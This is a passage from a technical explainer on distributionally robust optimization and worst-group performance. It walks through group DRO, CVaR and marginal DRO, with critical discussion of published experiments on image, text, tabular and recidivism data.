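Group DRO, the training algorithm for this objective, keeps one weight per group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high losses, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to them. It takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

The experiments concerned shortcut features, which predict the label in the training data but are not part of what the label means. For the Waterbirds data set, Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A network can do well on average by relying on the background. The other data sets were CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut, and MultiNLI, where negation words such as "never" predict that two sentences contradict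 each other. Each combination of label and shortcut is a group.

| Data set | Share of smallest group | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, equal sampling of groups | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's. All three methods used the regularization settings and stopping time that did best on the worst validation group. With standard settings and training to convergence, group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA (41.1% for both), because both networks fitted nearly every training example.

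Equal sampling failed on MultiNLI because some groups are harder to fit than others, and fixed weights cannot adjust to that. For convex losses, some fixed set of weights always gives a robust solution, but finding those weights amounts to solving the DRO problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist.

Groups defined by a rough proxy for the right variable can provide most of the benefit of the correct groups. In a further test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender attribute with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes such as "smiling", which gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

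### Topics in a body of text

A language model assigns probabilities to sentences and has no separate input, so an adversary who can reweight individual sentences can always choose the strangest ones. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) therefore used a sentence's topic as the core attribute $Z$, so that only the mix of topics may change. The sentences had no topic labels, so the researchers sorted them into ten topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together.

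The adversary chooses topics greedily, as it chose patient types in the example with four types. If the topics are equally common and $\alpha=0.2$, the worst population consists of the two topics with the highest losses.

The topics alone did not solve the problem, because news sentences are harder for any model to predict than restaurant reviews, so training on the raw loss would focus nearly entirely on news. Oren and colleagues estimated the unavoidable part of each topic's loss by fitting a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, to that topic alone. They then subtracted this estimate from the topic's loss. This correction resembles minimizing regret instead of loss, and it needs only the differences in difficulty between topics, since adding the same constant to every topic's estimate has no effect.

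In the experiments, the training sentences were a mix of Yelp reviews and newswire text in known proportions, and the test sentences were all reviews. The score was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words that would be as hard to predict as the real one, so lower is better. A model trained only on reviews scored 32. Adding news until it made up 90% of the text raised this to 43, although the number of reviews did not fall. Topic-level CVaR lowered it by 5.5 points, about half of the increase. CVaR without topics gave a perplexity above 80 at every mixture. On hotel reviews, which resemble the Yelp restaurant reviews but were not in the training data, topic-level CVaR lowered perplexity by 4 points.

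In the main runs, $\alpha$ matched the true share of reviews, with a floor of 0.2, below which training became unstable. A poor choice of $\alpha$ raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points. The models date from 2019 and are very small by current standards.

### Clusters inside a class

For images, a trained network can supply the groups. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, address classes with hidden subclasses, such as a "benign" label that covers several kinds of skin lesion. Their method, George, has two stages:

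1. Train a network by ERM on the broad classes, take the activations of its next-to-last layer, and cluster each class's images by these activations. A measure of how well separated the clusters are determines their number.
2. Train a new network by group DRO with the clusters as groups.

The argument for clustering is that a network can treat two subclasses differently only if it represents them differently. Within one class, the network's error depends only on its activations, so the gap between two subclasses' error rates is at most the total variation distance between their activations (the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event). If one subclass has an error rate 40 points higher, someone who saw only the activations could correctly guess an image's subclass at least 70% of the time if the two were equally likely. A clustering algorithm may still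 draw the boundary in the wrong place. Standard methods such as k-means often missed small clusters, which tended to be the rare subclasses with poor performance, so Sohoni and colleagues split the clusters further and filtered out the spurious ones.

On four image tasks, George, which infers the subclasses, reduced the worst subclass's error rate by 22% on average, a little under half of the 51% reduction from group DRO with the true subclass labels. Clustering on activations from a separately pre-trained network improved the results further, in some cases almost to the level reached with true labels. Performance on the worst cluster was also a better estimate of worst-subclass performance than overall performance was, with a gap less than half as large.

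A simpler way to guess the groups is to look at a model's mistakes. After one pass through the Waterbirds training images, the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues classified 86.2% of them correctly, but only 7.1% of those in its worst group. If that group was the waterbirds on land, it made up about 8% of the mistakes (52 of roughly 660) but 1.2% of the training data (56 images). Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) uses this idea. It trains a first model briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Where labels are noisy, those examples include mislabelled ones, which the second model then learns more thoroughly.

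### Why a minimum size covers groups that no one recorded

Suppose that a share $a\ge\alpha$ of the population has some trait $G$, recorded or not. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that a person with input $x$ has the trait. By Bayes' rule, the density ratio between the inputs of people with the trait and the inputs of everyone is

$$\frac{dP_{X\mid G}}{dP_X}(x)=\frac{g(x)}{a}\;\le\;\frac1a\;\le\;\frac1\alpha,$$

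because $g(x)$ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The group's input distribution is therefore in the set $\mathcal P_\alpha$. If people with the trait also have the same distribution of labels at each input as everyone else, their expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid G]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[g(X)\mu(X)]}{a}=\mathbb{E}[\mu(X)]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g(X),\mu(X)\big)}{a}\;\le\;W_\alpha.$$

Under this condition on the labels, a hidden group has a higher loss than average only if its members tend to have inputs on which the model does badly. If the inputs carry no information about the trait, $g$ is constant, so the covariance is zero and the group's loss equals the average.

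In the example of the four patient types, suppose that 2% of the younger patients at each hospital need an interpreter, as do 36% of the older patients at hospital A and 60% of the older patients at hospital B. These patients make up 10% of the total. Their error rate is 0.56, which is above the average of 0.23 but below the worst case of 0.70 for $\alpha=0.1$. The bound of 0.70 would also hold for any other trait shared by 10% of patients.

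The set has to be large to cover all these groups. With 100 equally likely inputs and $\alpha=0.1$, there are about 17 trillion ways to pick the ten inputs that form a subpopulation, while group DRO with ten listed groups has only ten cases to check. If the listed groups have the same labels at each input and each has a share of at least $\alpha$, the set also contains every mixture of them, so its worst-case loss is at least as high as that of group DRO.

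### Can the losses reveal hidden groups?

Duchi and Namkoong give two examples in which CVaR finds the best compromise between groups without group labels. They use the joint set, which ranks individual losses. In the simpler example, each group's outcomes are normally distributed around its own centre with the same spread, and the model predicts one point for everyone. At $\alpha=1$ the solution is the average of all outcomes. As $\alpha$ falls to zero, it approaches the minimax solution, the point whose distance to the farthest group centre is smallest.

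The reason is the shape of the normal distribution's tails. The most extreme losses come almost entirely from the group whose centre is farthest from the prediction, however rare that group is, so lowering them means moving towards it. The effect can require a very small $\alpha$, though. Take a group with 90% of the population centred at 0 and a group with 10% centred at 2, both with noise of standard deviation 1. Solving for the CVaR minimizer numerically gives:

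| $\alpha$ | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.025 | 0.50 |
| 0.00000003 | 0.80 |
| Limit at 0 | 1.00 |

When $\alpha$ equals the minority's true share, the prediction moves only a fifth of the way from the average to the minimax point. A modeller who knew the groups would reach the minimax point, 1, directly by minimizing the worse of the two average losses. To reach 0.8 without group labels, she would need billions of cases for even a hundred to fall in the tail.

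The other example is a linear regression in which each group has its own slopes, and the solution again approaches the minimax one as $\alpha$ falls to zero. At $\alpha=1$ the paper equates the least-squares solution with the plain average of the groups' slopes, which is right if all groups have the same input covariance but not in general. In both examples the distribution of labels given inputs differs between groups, so the marginal set would not protect the minority. The example with group centres has no inputs, so marginal DRO would return the ordinary average.

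### Users who leave when a service works badly

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) applies the joint approach to a service that retrains on its own users' data. If a speech recognizer works badly for people with a minority accent, some of them stop using it. The next model then has less data from this group and may work even worse for those who remain.

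The paper protects the groups with a $\chi^2$ ball, the set of distributions with $\mathbb{E}[(L-1)^2]\le r$, where $L$ is the density ratio for whole examples. It shows that with $r=(1/\alpha-1)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share, the worst-case loss over the ball is an upper bound on every group's loss, even if the groups have different labels for the same input. The smaller radius $r=1/\alpha-1$ is enough, by the same bound on $\mathbb{E}[L^2]$ as for the Rényi ball of order 2. At $\alpha=0.1$, the radius is 9 instead of 81.

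One of their examples shows how ERM can amplify a small imbalance. Two groups have outcomes of $+1$ and $-1$, the model predicts one number $\theta$ for everyone, and the loss is squared error. After each round a fraction $e^{-R}$ of a group stays, where $R$ is its loss, and the same number of new users joins each group. If the groups are equal, ERM predicts 0, both losses are 1, and 37% of users stay. Now let one group be larger by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ and the other smaller by the same fraction:

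- ERM predicts the mean, which is $\varepsilon$ in the larger group's direction.
- The larger group's loss falls to about $1-2\varepsilon$, so its members stay at a rate about $2\varepsilon$ higher.
- Its returning users therefore exceed their normal number by about $3\varepsilon$. Returning users make up 37% of the total, so the next round's imbalance is about $1.10\,\varepsilon$.

The imbalance grows by about 10% per round. If the model instead minimizes the larger of the two losses, it predicts 0 whatever the group sizes, and the imbalance shrinks to 37% of its size each round. The $\chi^2$ ball gives this solution if its radius is large enough to cover the smaller group, because everyone in a group has the same loss here. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the bound is tight in such cases and loosens as losses vary more within groups. This variation also slowed the approach to the minimax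 point in the example with two group centres.

The researchers tested the idea on people with an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained bigram models by ERM and by DRO on five mixes of the two dialects. A thousand paid participants each typed ten tweets with one of the ten resulting systems, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. From these answers, the researchers simulated many rounds of users staying and leaving. DRO raised the African-American English group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight decline for the other group.

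No service lost any users in this experiment, and participants did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed. Their comments suggested that they especially valued completions of slang, which the training loss does not measure. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the group with the highest losses may not have suffered discrimination. They also warn that an attacker who inserts bad data can create a cluster of high losses that looks like a minority.

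### Waterbirds on land

An adversary who can only reweight inputs can still upweight a group defined partly by its label, such as "waterbird on land", if the image determines the label. The photograph also shows the background, so the image then determines the group, which makes the group a subpopulation of the inputs. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.17%, so the set contains them only if $\alpha$ is 0.0117 or less. An $\alpha$ that small allows some images to become 86 times as common.

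An $\alpha$ larger than a group's share protects that group only weakly. At $\alpha=0.05$, waterbirds on land can make up at most 23% of the shifted population. If losses are nonnegative, a group with share $a<\alpha$ has a loss of at most $(\alpha/a)\,W_\alpha$, because it can fill only a fraction $a/\alpha$ of the shifted population. Here the factor $\alpha/a$ is 4.3, so a worst-case error of 10% would still allow an error rate of up to 43% on waterbirds on land.

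Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.0117 covers the group but makes the error rate useless as a criterion. When the image determines the label, the marginal worst-case error, like the joint one, is $\min\{1,e/\alpha\}$, where $e$ is the average error. On Waterbirds, the average error was 3.0% for the ERM network and 6.5% for the group DRO network. Both exceed 1.17%, so each network has a worst-case error of 1, although their worst-group accuracies were 63.7% and 91.4%. At $\alpha=0.1$, the worst-case errors are 0.30 for ERM and 0.65 for group DRO, so the criterion favors the ERM network, which relies on the background. Knowing the groups, even roughly, makes it possible to choose the group DRO network instead.

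The estimator of Duchi and colleagues limits the adversary to smooth weights, so it depends on a good measure of distance between images. If distance mainly reflects the background, the nearest neighbours of a waterbird in a forest are landbirds in forests. The estimator would then average the waterbird's high loss with its neighbours' low losses and treat it as noise. A measure that also reflected the kind of bird would keep the waterbirds on land together, but choosing it takes much the same knowledge as listing the groups.

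### Choosing settings without group labels

A method that trains without group labels may still use them for tuning. Just Train Twice needs them in a validation set, and Oren and colleagues chose their training settings on Yelp reviews, the text they later tested on. George avoids this by keeping the version of the network that does best on its worst validation cluster.

Even where group labels exist, a small group makes tuning noisy. Sagawa and colleagues built a validation set for Waterbirds in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. A random fifth of the original data would have had about 14 waterbirds on land, so one more correct image would have raised the measured accuracy on that group by about seven points. They acknowledge that tuning would be harder with a random sample.

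Duchi and Namkoong suggest two substitutes for group labels. One is to sort the training data by outcome, cut it into five equal parts, hold out a fifth of each, and choose the settings with the lowest loss on the worst held-out part. The other is to tune on a small extra sample from any subpopulation known to do worse than average, even if it is not the one that matters most. In their simulations, both methods performed well on the worst subpopulation, with a moderate drop in average performance.

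## Does training against these sets work on real data?

The method that needs neither group labels nor several labels per input, the estimator that moves loss between neighbouring examples, has a short experimental record. Duchi and colleagues tested it on one simulated regression and three small data sets, always with linear or quadratic models. Their baselines were ERM and joint DRO with the same minimum size $\alpha$. For joint DRO they minimized

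$$\eta+\frac1\alpha\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i-\eta)_+^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

with $p=1$, which gives the ordinary CVaR of the losses, and with $p=2$, which matches their own estimator.

### A simulation with a known answer

The simulation extends the regression with noise on one side, in which the 15% of inputs left of zero need a different slope from the rest. Duchi and colleagues added input variables that do not affect the outcome, for a total of 1, 10 or 50 variables. They trained all robust models at $\alpha=0.3$ without regularization, then measured the loss on the worst 5% of inputs. That share is a third of the true minority, so the test also covers differences within the minority.

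With 1 or 10 inputs, marginal DRO was substantially better than both baselines from about 500 examples on. With 50 inputs, it improved more slowly but beat both baselines once the sample exceeded 1,000. It lost to joint DRO in only one setting, which the paper gives as $n=d=100$. The experiment used 1, 10 and 50 inputs, so this probably means 100 examples with 50 inputs.

These results are much better than the theory suggests, since the upper bound on the error shrinks extremely slowly in 50 dimensions. *Distributionally Robust Losses* (2020), another version of the same paper, also gives a lower bound. For conditional risks of smoothness $\beta$, the excess of any estimator over the best value of the $L^p$ bound is, for some distribution, at least of order

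$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d')},$$

where $d'$ is $d$ for odd $d$ and $d-1$ for even $d$. With $\beta=1$ and 50 inputs the exponent is about 0.04, so halving the error could take some 50 million times as much data. The lower bound concerns the hardest distributions, though, and in the simulation only one input matters.

The estimator has no built-in information about which input matters, and in 50 dimensions the distances between examples are unlikely to reveal it. Two examples with the same value of the relevant input are typically about 5.7 apart because the other 49 inputs differ, while two at opposite ends of its range are about 6.1 apart. Since nearly all examples are about equally far from each other, the estimator behaves more like a compromise between ERM and joint DRO than like a search for hard regions.

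Such a compromise can still outperform both baselines, because it was tuned with unusually good information. Duchi and colleagues chose the smoothness ratio $L/\epsilon$ using 100 labels for each of 1,000 held-out inputs. Those 100,000 labels often far outnumbered the training examples. The method reduces to ERM when the ratio is zero and approaches joint DRO when it is very large, so measuring the worst-case loss this precisely makes it possible to pick the best point between the two baselines, which have no comparable setting to tune.

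For one input, the best achievable results follow from the stated distribution. As the sample grows, a fitted line $\theta x$ has the following average loss on the worst 5% of inputs:

| Slope $\theta$ | Where it comes from | Loss on the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The paper's uniform fit | 1.15 |
| 0.18 | Lowest possible loss on the worst 5% | 1.07 |
| 0.63 | Equal losses in the two groups | 1.36 |
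| 0.66 | ERM | 1.38 |
| 1 | The paper's ERM fit | 1.67 |

A robust method can therefore lower ERM's loss on the worst 5% by at most 23%, from 1.38 to 1.07. That is a real gain, but smaller than one would expect from the paper's slopes.

The table also casts doubt on a test of what happens when the modeller guesses $\alpha$ wrongly. Duchi and colleagues trained at $\alpha=0.3$, twice the minority's true share, and evaluated on subpopulations of different sizes. They report that marginal DRO stayed within 1.2 times the loss of an oracle at every size, while ERM and joint DRO had substantially higher losses on the tails. The oracle is the model with the lowest maximum loss over the two groups. On the stated distribution, the oracle has a slope of 0.63, and ERM's loss on the worst 5% is only about 1.02 times the oracle's. With the slopes that the paper names, 0 and 1, the ratio would be 1.45.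 The simulated data or the oracle probably differed from the written description. The result still suggests that guessing 0.3 instead of 0.15 did little harm, but the factor of 1.2 is hard to interpret.

The method was more sensitive to $L/\epsilon$. With two inputs and 1,000 examples, it beat joint DRO for values of $L/\epsilon$ spanning several orders of magnitude. Duchi and colleagues expect this range to narrow as inputs are added, so the choice of $L/\epsilon$ would matter most on data sets with many inputs, where it is also hardest to choose well. Replacing absolute loss with squared loss did not qualitatively change the results.

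Running time was 2 to 3 times that of the baselines, mostly because each gradient step also updates the matrix $B$. The timing comes from only 100 examples, so it is weak evidence about running time on larger data sets.

### Ratings of word similarity

WS353 is a data set of word pairs that people rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 10, with 13 ratings per pair. Duchi and colleagues represented each word by its GloVe vector, a list of numbers computed from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. With $x$ as the difference between the two vectors, the model predicts the rating as

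$$x^\top\theta_1x+\theta_2,$$

where $\theta_1$ is a matrix and $\theta_2$ a number. They trained on 1,989 individual ratings with absolute loss and $\alpha=0.3$, and gave every method the ridge penalty that worked best for ERM.

The test measured each prediction's error against the average human rating, then averaged the errors over the worst-predicted word pairs, from the worst 1% up to all of them. Every method had a low average error over all pairs. On the worst 5% or so, ERM's predictions were close to random. Joint DRO cut the error on those pairs by nearly half, and marginal DRO cut it further.

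This is the clearest success on real data, and the setting suits the estimator. The 1,989 training ratings apparently cover 153 word pairs, with all 13 ratings for each. Duchi and colleagues did not tell the estimator which ratings belong together, but ratings of the same pair have identical inputs, so the estimator averages them automatically. The experiment shows that this averaging helps, but not how well the method works when every input is unique. Duchi and colleagues also used replicate ratings to choose $L/\epsilon$.

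The test set is also small. It has 246 averaged ratings according to an earlier version of the paper, so the worst 5% is about 12 word pairs and the worst 1% is two or three. A few odd pairs could account for much of the difference between the methods, and the paper does not mention repeating the experiment on different splits.

The ridge penalty probably matters as well. Published GloVe vectors have at least 25 dimensions, which gives the quadratic model at least 325 free coefficients in $\theta_1$. With 153 different inputs, a model without a penalty could match the best prediction for every training pair, and reweighting the pairs would then change nothing. The differences between ERM and the robust methods must therefore come largely from the penalty, which forces the model to trade accuracy on some pairs for accuracy on others. All methods used a penalty tuned for ERM, so a weaker one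 might have helped ERM on the hardest pairs but raised its average error.

### From red wine to white

The wine task deliberately violates the assumptions of marginal DRO, so none of the method's guarantees apply. Duchi and colleagues trained linear models with absolute loss to predict a wine's subjective quality score from its measured chemical properties, using 1,500 red wines for training and white wines for testing. White wines are not a subpopulation of red wines, and their chemistry is likely distinct, so the test inputs may lie where there are no training data. A white wine may also get a different score than a red wine with the same chemistry.

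Because the data had no replicate labels, the evaluation used the joint worst-case loss on the white wines, the same kind of loss that joint DRO minimizes on its training data. Marginal DRO still did better than joint DRO and ERM at every subpopulation size, including 100%, which is the average over all white wines. This held for values of $L/\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 300. Both versions of the paper report this pattern, though they give different minimum subpopulation sizes for training (0.15 and 0.3). *Distributionally Robust Losses* adds that the $L^p$ version was more accurate on these data than the alternative classes of adversary functions.

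The method succeeded over a wide range of ratios $L/\epsilon$, which is encouraging because the result did not depend on a lucky choice. But the penalty multiplies this ratio by the distance between wines, so the width of the range depends on the units of the chemical measurements. If one property takes values in the hundreds, a ratio of 0.1 is already far from ERM.

It is less clear what the experiment is evidence for. The adversary during training could only choose among kinds of red wine, so a gain on white wines must be a side effect. Perhaps a line that fits unusual red wines better also extends better to whites. That is plausible, but the experiment tests only transfer from red to white, and a shift of this kind could just as well favour another method. Training on white wines and testing on red would have been an easy further check.

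### Predicting reoffending

The COMPAS data record the demographic traits and offences of people convicted of crimes, and the label is whether they committed another crime after release. The data have ten binary variables, seven of which split the people into two groups with more than ten observations each. Duchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers with logistic loss on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest, over 100 random splits. They set $\alpha=0.4$, roughly the non-white share of the American population, and again tuned the ridge penalty for ERM.

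For each variable, the table shows ERM's error rate, in percent, on people with the trait or people without it, whichever is higher. For the other methods, it shows the change in this worst-group error rate relative to ERM, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Old | Young | Black | Hispanic | Other race | Female | Misdemeanour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 37.7 | 44.6 | 37.7 | 37.5 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 37.6 |
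| Joint DRO, $p=2$ | +10.0 | +4.0 | +9.7 | +9.6 | +10.9 | +9.2 | +9.0 |
| Joint DRO, $p=1$ | +5.8 | +1.2 | +5.2 | +7.4 | +6.6 | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Marginal DRO, $L=0.01$ | −0.7 | +1.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −2.4 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Marginal DRO, $L=0.001$ | −1.1 | +0.4 | −1.4 | −2.1 | −2.6 | −1.9 | −1.8 |

The margins of error are 0.7 to 1.1 points for marginal DRO and 1.5 to 2.3 for joint DRO. Joint DRO was worse than ERM in every column, although for "Young" with $p=1$ the difference is within the margin of error. This fits how the joint adversary responds to noisy labels. Around 37% of predictions are wrong, so an adversary that can select the worst 40% of cases can choose almost entirely errors, many of them errors on people whose behaviour the recorded variables do not explain.

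Marginal DRO lowered the worst-group error by 0.7 to 2.6 points in six columns and raised it in the "Young" column. Duchi and colleagues nevertheless write that the largest reduction, 3%, occurred in the split between young and old. The largest reduction in their table is 2.6 points, for "Other race", and *Distributionally Robust Losses* keeps both the sentence and the table unchanged. An earlier version of the paper included results for three larger smoothness constants, and the nearest match among them is a 2.2-point reduction for "Young" at $L=10$. At that constant, marginal DRO's error in the other columns ranged from 0.2 points below ERM's to 1.0 point above it. At $L=100$, marginal DRO was worse than ERM in every column, by up to 10.1 points.

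The failure on "Young" matters more than the size of the gains elsewhere, because a method designed for the worst subpopulation should first help the group on which ERM does worst. That group is in the "Young" split, where ERM's worst-group error is 44.6%, compared with less than 38% in every other column.

The six improvements are also not fully independent. ERM's error rates in these columns all lie between 37.5% and 37.9%. When few people have a trait, the worse group may be everyone else, whose error rate is close to the overall rate. A single drop of one or two points in overall error could then produce most of the gains in the table. The margins of error understate the uncertainty about new defendants, because they come from heavily overlapping random splits of the same data.

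It is doubtful that the adversary even produced the gains. At $p=2$, the weights it gives two people can differ by at most $L/\epsilon$ times the distance between them, and a typical weight is about 1. Two people who differ on all ten binary variables are about 3.2 apart. If the table's $L$ is the ratio $L/\epsilon$ that Duchi and colleagues tune elsewhere, their weights differ by at most about 0.03 at 0.01 and 0.003 at 0.001. An adversary this weak leaves the training data almost unchanged. Yet the weaker setting did better in all seven columns, even though at $L=0$ the objective becomes that of ERM and the gain should be zero. A difference in how the two methods were optimized, or in the effective strength of the ridge penalty, could explain this pattern. Running the marginal DRO code at $L=0$ would settle the question.

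The experiment also avoids the weakness of the covariate-shift assumption that Duchi and colleagues illustrate with this task. Race and age are among the model's inputs, so people with the same inputs belong to the same groups, and the distribution of labels given inputs cannot differ between groups. Unrecorded income would be a problem only for groups that the inputs do not identify. With $\alpha=0.4$, the guarantee covers no group smaller than 40% of the data, which probably excludes several of the seven traits, such as being Hispanic.

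### Comparisons by other researchers

A limited search, up to October 2026, found no independent replication of these experiments and no benchmark from 2025 or 2026 that includes the estimator. The method's matrix of $n^2$ variables, which makes it awkward for the data sets that people now use as benchmarks, is a likelier obstacle than access, since Duchi and colleagues published their code. *DRO* (2025) describes a Python library with a common interface for generating data, fitting robust models and diagnosing them. Results from the library's developers would not be independent, because it is hosted by the laboratory of Hongseok Namkoong, who co-wrote the marginal DRO paper.

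Recent comparisons of DRO methods test other algorithms. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) compares its own optimizer, ALSO, with ordinary training, fixed weights and four DRO methods (DRAGO, Spectral Risk, FastDRO and RECOVER) on 14 tabular data sets, with 15 runs on each. The data sets have features that should favour robust methods, such as a shift between training and test data, unbalanced classes or extreme target values. ALSO gave the best result on most of them, so the winner is again the method that the paper introduces, as in the marginal DRO paper. The four competing DRO methods weight examples by their losses, as joint DRO does, so the results do not show whether limiting the adversary to inputs would have helped.

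*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows how much room there is for robust training to help on tabular data. It reports mean and worst scores on five data sets for methods that have no group labels. Two of the standard methods, XGBoost and CatBoost, are gradient-boosted trees. TabICL and TabDPT are foundation models, which are networks pre-trained on many tables.

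| Method | Mean score, average of five data sets | Worst score, average of five data sets | Worst score, Bank | Worst score, Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ERM | 72.1 | 44.7 | 42.0 | 28.5 |
| XGBoost | 72.9 | 46.0 | 33.9 | 30.7 |
| CatBoost | 72.8 | 46.0 | 34.4 | 31.0 |
| TabICL | 73.6 | 47.5 | 40.4 | 31.5 |
| TabDPT with retrieval | 72.6 | 46.2 | 37.5 | 30.2 |

Averaged over the five data sets, the worst score is 26 to 27.5 points below the mean, depending on the method, and the five methods' worst scores differ by less than three points. Neither boosted trees nor pre-training comes close to removing the gap, although Wen and colleagues found that a richer model class can remove the need for a robust objective. On the Bank data, the plain neural network has the highest worst score of the five methods.

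Marginal DRO would not necessarily narrow a gap of this size. If the scores are accuracies, a worst score near 30 on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a borrower defaults, is worse than guessing. That would be natural if the groups depend on the label, for instance borrowers of a certain kind who defaulted. When the inputs do not determine the label, such a group is not a subpopulation of the inputs, and an adversary that can reweight only inputs cannot isolate it. A fair test of the estimator would need groups defined by inputs alone, or a benchmark that separates the kinds of shift, such as the 2026 benchmark of DRO methods under diverse types of shift cited in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*.

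For text and images, the strongest results for robust training come from methods that use listed or inferred groups. The published marginal DRO experiments do not include a deep network trained from raw text or images.

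## What happens if the labels given the inputs change too?

Marginal DRO protects a group only if its members have the same distribution of labels given the inputs as everyone else. A developer who is not allowed to record traits such as race, or who has no data on factors such as income, cannot assume this.

### A group that does worse than the "worst case"

Suppose a data set of people released from prison records only whether the offence was theft or fraud, and each makes up half of the cases. Nobody has recorded whether a person has a steady income. For each offence, half of the people have one and half do not, and they reoffend at these invented rates:

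| Offence | With steady income | Without | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Fraud | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Both overall reoffending rates are below one half, so the best prediction from the offence alone is that nobody will reoffend. The model's error rate then equals the reoffending rate. At $\alpha=0.2$, an adversary who can only reweight offences chooses a population of thieves, so the marginal worst case is 0.30.

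Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the population and has the same mix of offences as everyone else, but 90% of its members lack a steady income, compared with 40% of the majority. Its error rate is $0.9\times0.4+0.1\times0.2=0.38$ for theft and 0.28 for fraud, or 0.33 overall. This is above the worst case of 0.30, even though the group meets the minimum size.

A smaller $\alpha$ would not help, because neither offence has a conditional risk above 0.30. More data would not help either, because 0.30 is the exact value for the whole population. The joint worst case covers the minority, but it is 1.00, because a quarter of all cases are errors and the adversary selects only a fifth of cases, so it can select only errors.

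### A limit on what the hidden variable can do

Duchi and colleagues propose a middle course. They call the unrecorded variable $C$ and let the adversary choose subpopulations by $X$ and $C$ together. They then assume that knowing $C$ never moves the conditional risk by more than a constant $\delta$:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X]-\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X,C]\,\big|\le\delta.$$

If every risk rises by $\delta$, CVaR also rises by $\delta$, so the worst case over $X$ and $C$ is at most $W_\alpha+\delta$. In the example, $\delta=0.10$ and this bound is 0.40, which is also the exact value because thieves without a steady income make up a quarter of the population. An evaluator can therefore correct the worst case of a finished model by adding $\delta$.

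Adding the same constant to every candidate model would not change which one training selects. The estimator that Duchi and colleagues propose for training does something finer. For $p=2$ it is the objective that moves loss between neighbouring examples, with the penalty changed to

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon n^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(L\,\|X_i-X_j\|+2\delta\big)B_{ij}.$$

Moving loss between two examples now adds to the objective even when their inputs are identical. If all the examples around an input have the same loss, there is nothing to move and $\delta$ has no effect. If their losses differ, the estimator only partly averages them. This makes sense because a hidden variable can separate low-loss examples from high-loss ones at an input only if the losses there vary.

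In the earlier case of two examples with losses of 1 and 0, $2\delta/\epsilon$ now has the same effect as $L/\epsilon$ times the distance did. Even if the inputs are identical, the objective no longer fully averages the two losses, and once $2\delta/\epsilon$ reaches about 1.41, it moves nothing between them. The method therefore ranges from marginal DRO at $\delta=0$ to joint DRO at large $\delta$. Duchi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed model, the true $L^p$ norm is unlikely to exceed the estimate by much, but they do not bound how much the estimate may exceed the true norm.

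They tested the method on a variant of the regression with noise on one side, replacing the noise with a hidden variable $C$ that takes one of five values from −1 to 1. (The printed list contains 0.5 twice, probably a misprint for −0.5.) For a line with slope 1, the loss on the right is $|C|$, which averages 0.6 but is 1 when $C$ is −1 or 1. They trained at $\alpha=0.1$, then fixed $C$ at one value and measured the loss on the worst 5% of inputs.

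As the influence of $C$ grew, models trained with a larger $\delta$ had lower worst-case losses than those trained with a smaller one. ERM and joint DRO did worse. Duchi and colleagues say they roughly expected this. The test was hard because the worst 5% of inputs at one value of $C$ is only about 1% of the population, well below the 10% used in training. But they varied $\delta$ and compared the results, which a modeller who cannot observe $C$ could not do.

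### Samples that favour some labels

The hidden variable may also affect who ends up in the data. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) cites online surveys that overestimated how many Americans had been vaccinated. The surveys under-represented people without a college education by at least 20 percentage points, which an analyst can correct because the surveys recorded education. They probably also under-represented people who distrust health authorities, but they did not record that distrust.

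Let $S=1$ mean that a person from the target population is in the sample. Sahoo and colleagues assume that

$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{P(S=1\mid X=x,\,Y=y)}{P(S=1\mid X=x)}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

for some $\Gamma\ge1$. The recorded inputs may affect selection very strongly, but among people with the same inputs, the label may change the chance of selection by a factor of at most $\Gamma$. For continuous labels they show that this is the same as requiring that, at each input, the density ratio between the target's labels and the sample's labels lie between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$.

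The worst case at an input follows from the same greedy reasoning as before. The adversary gives weight $\Gamma$ to the worst $1/(\Gamma+1)$ of the losses and $1/\Gamma$ to the others, which makes the weights average to one. The resulting loss is

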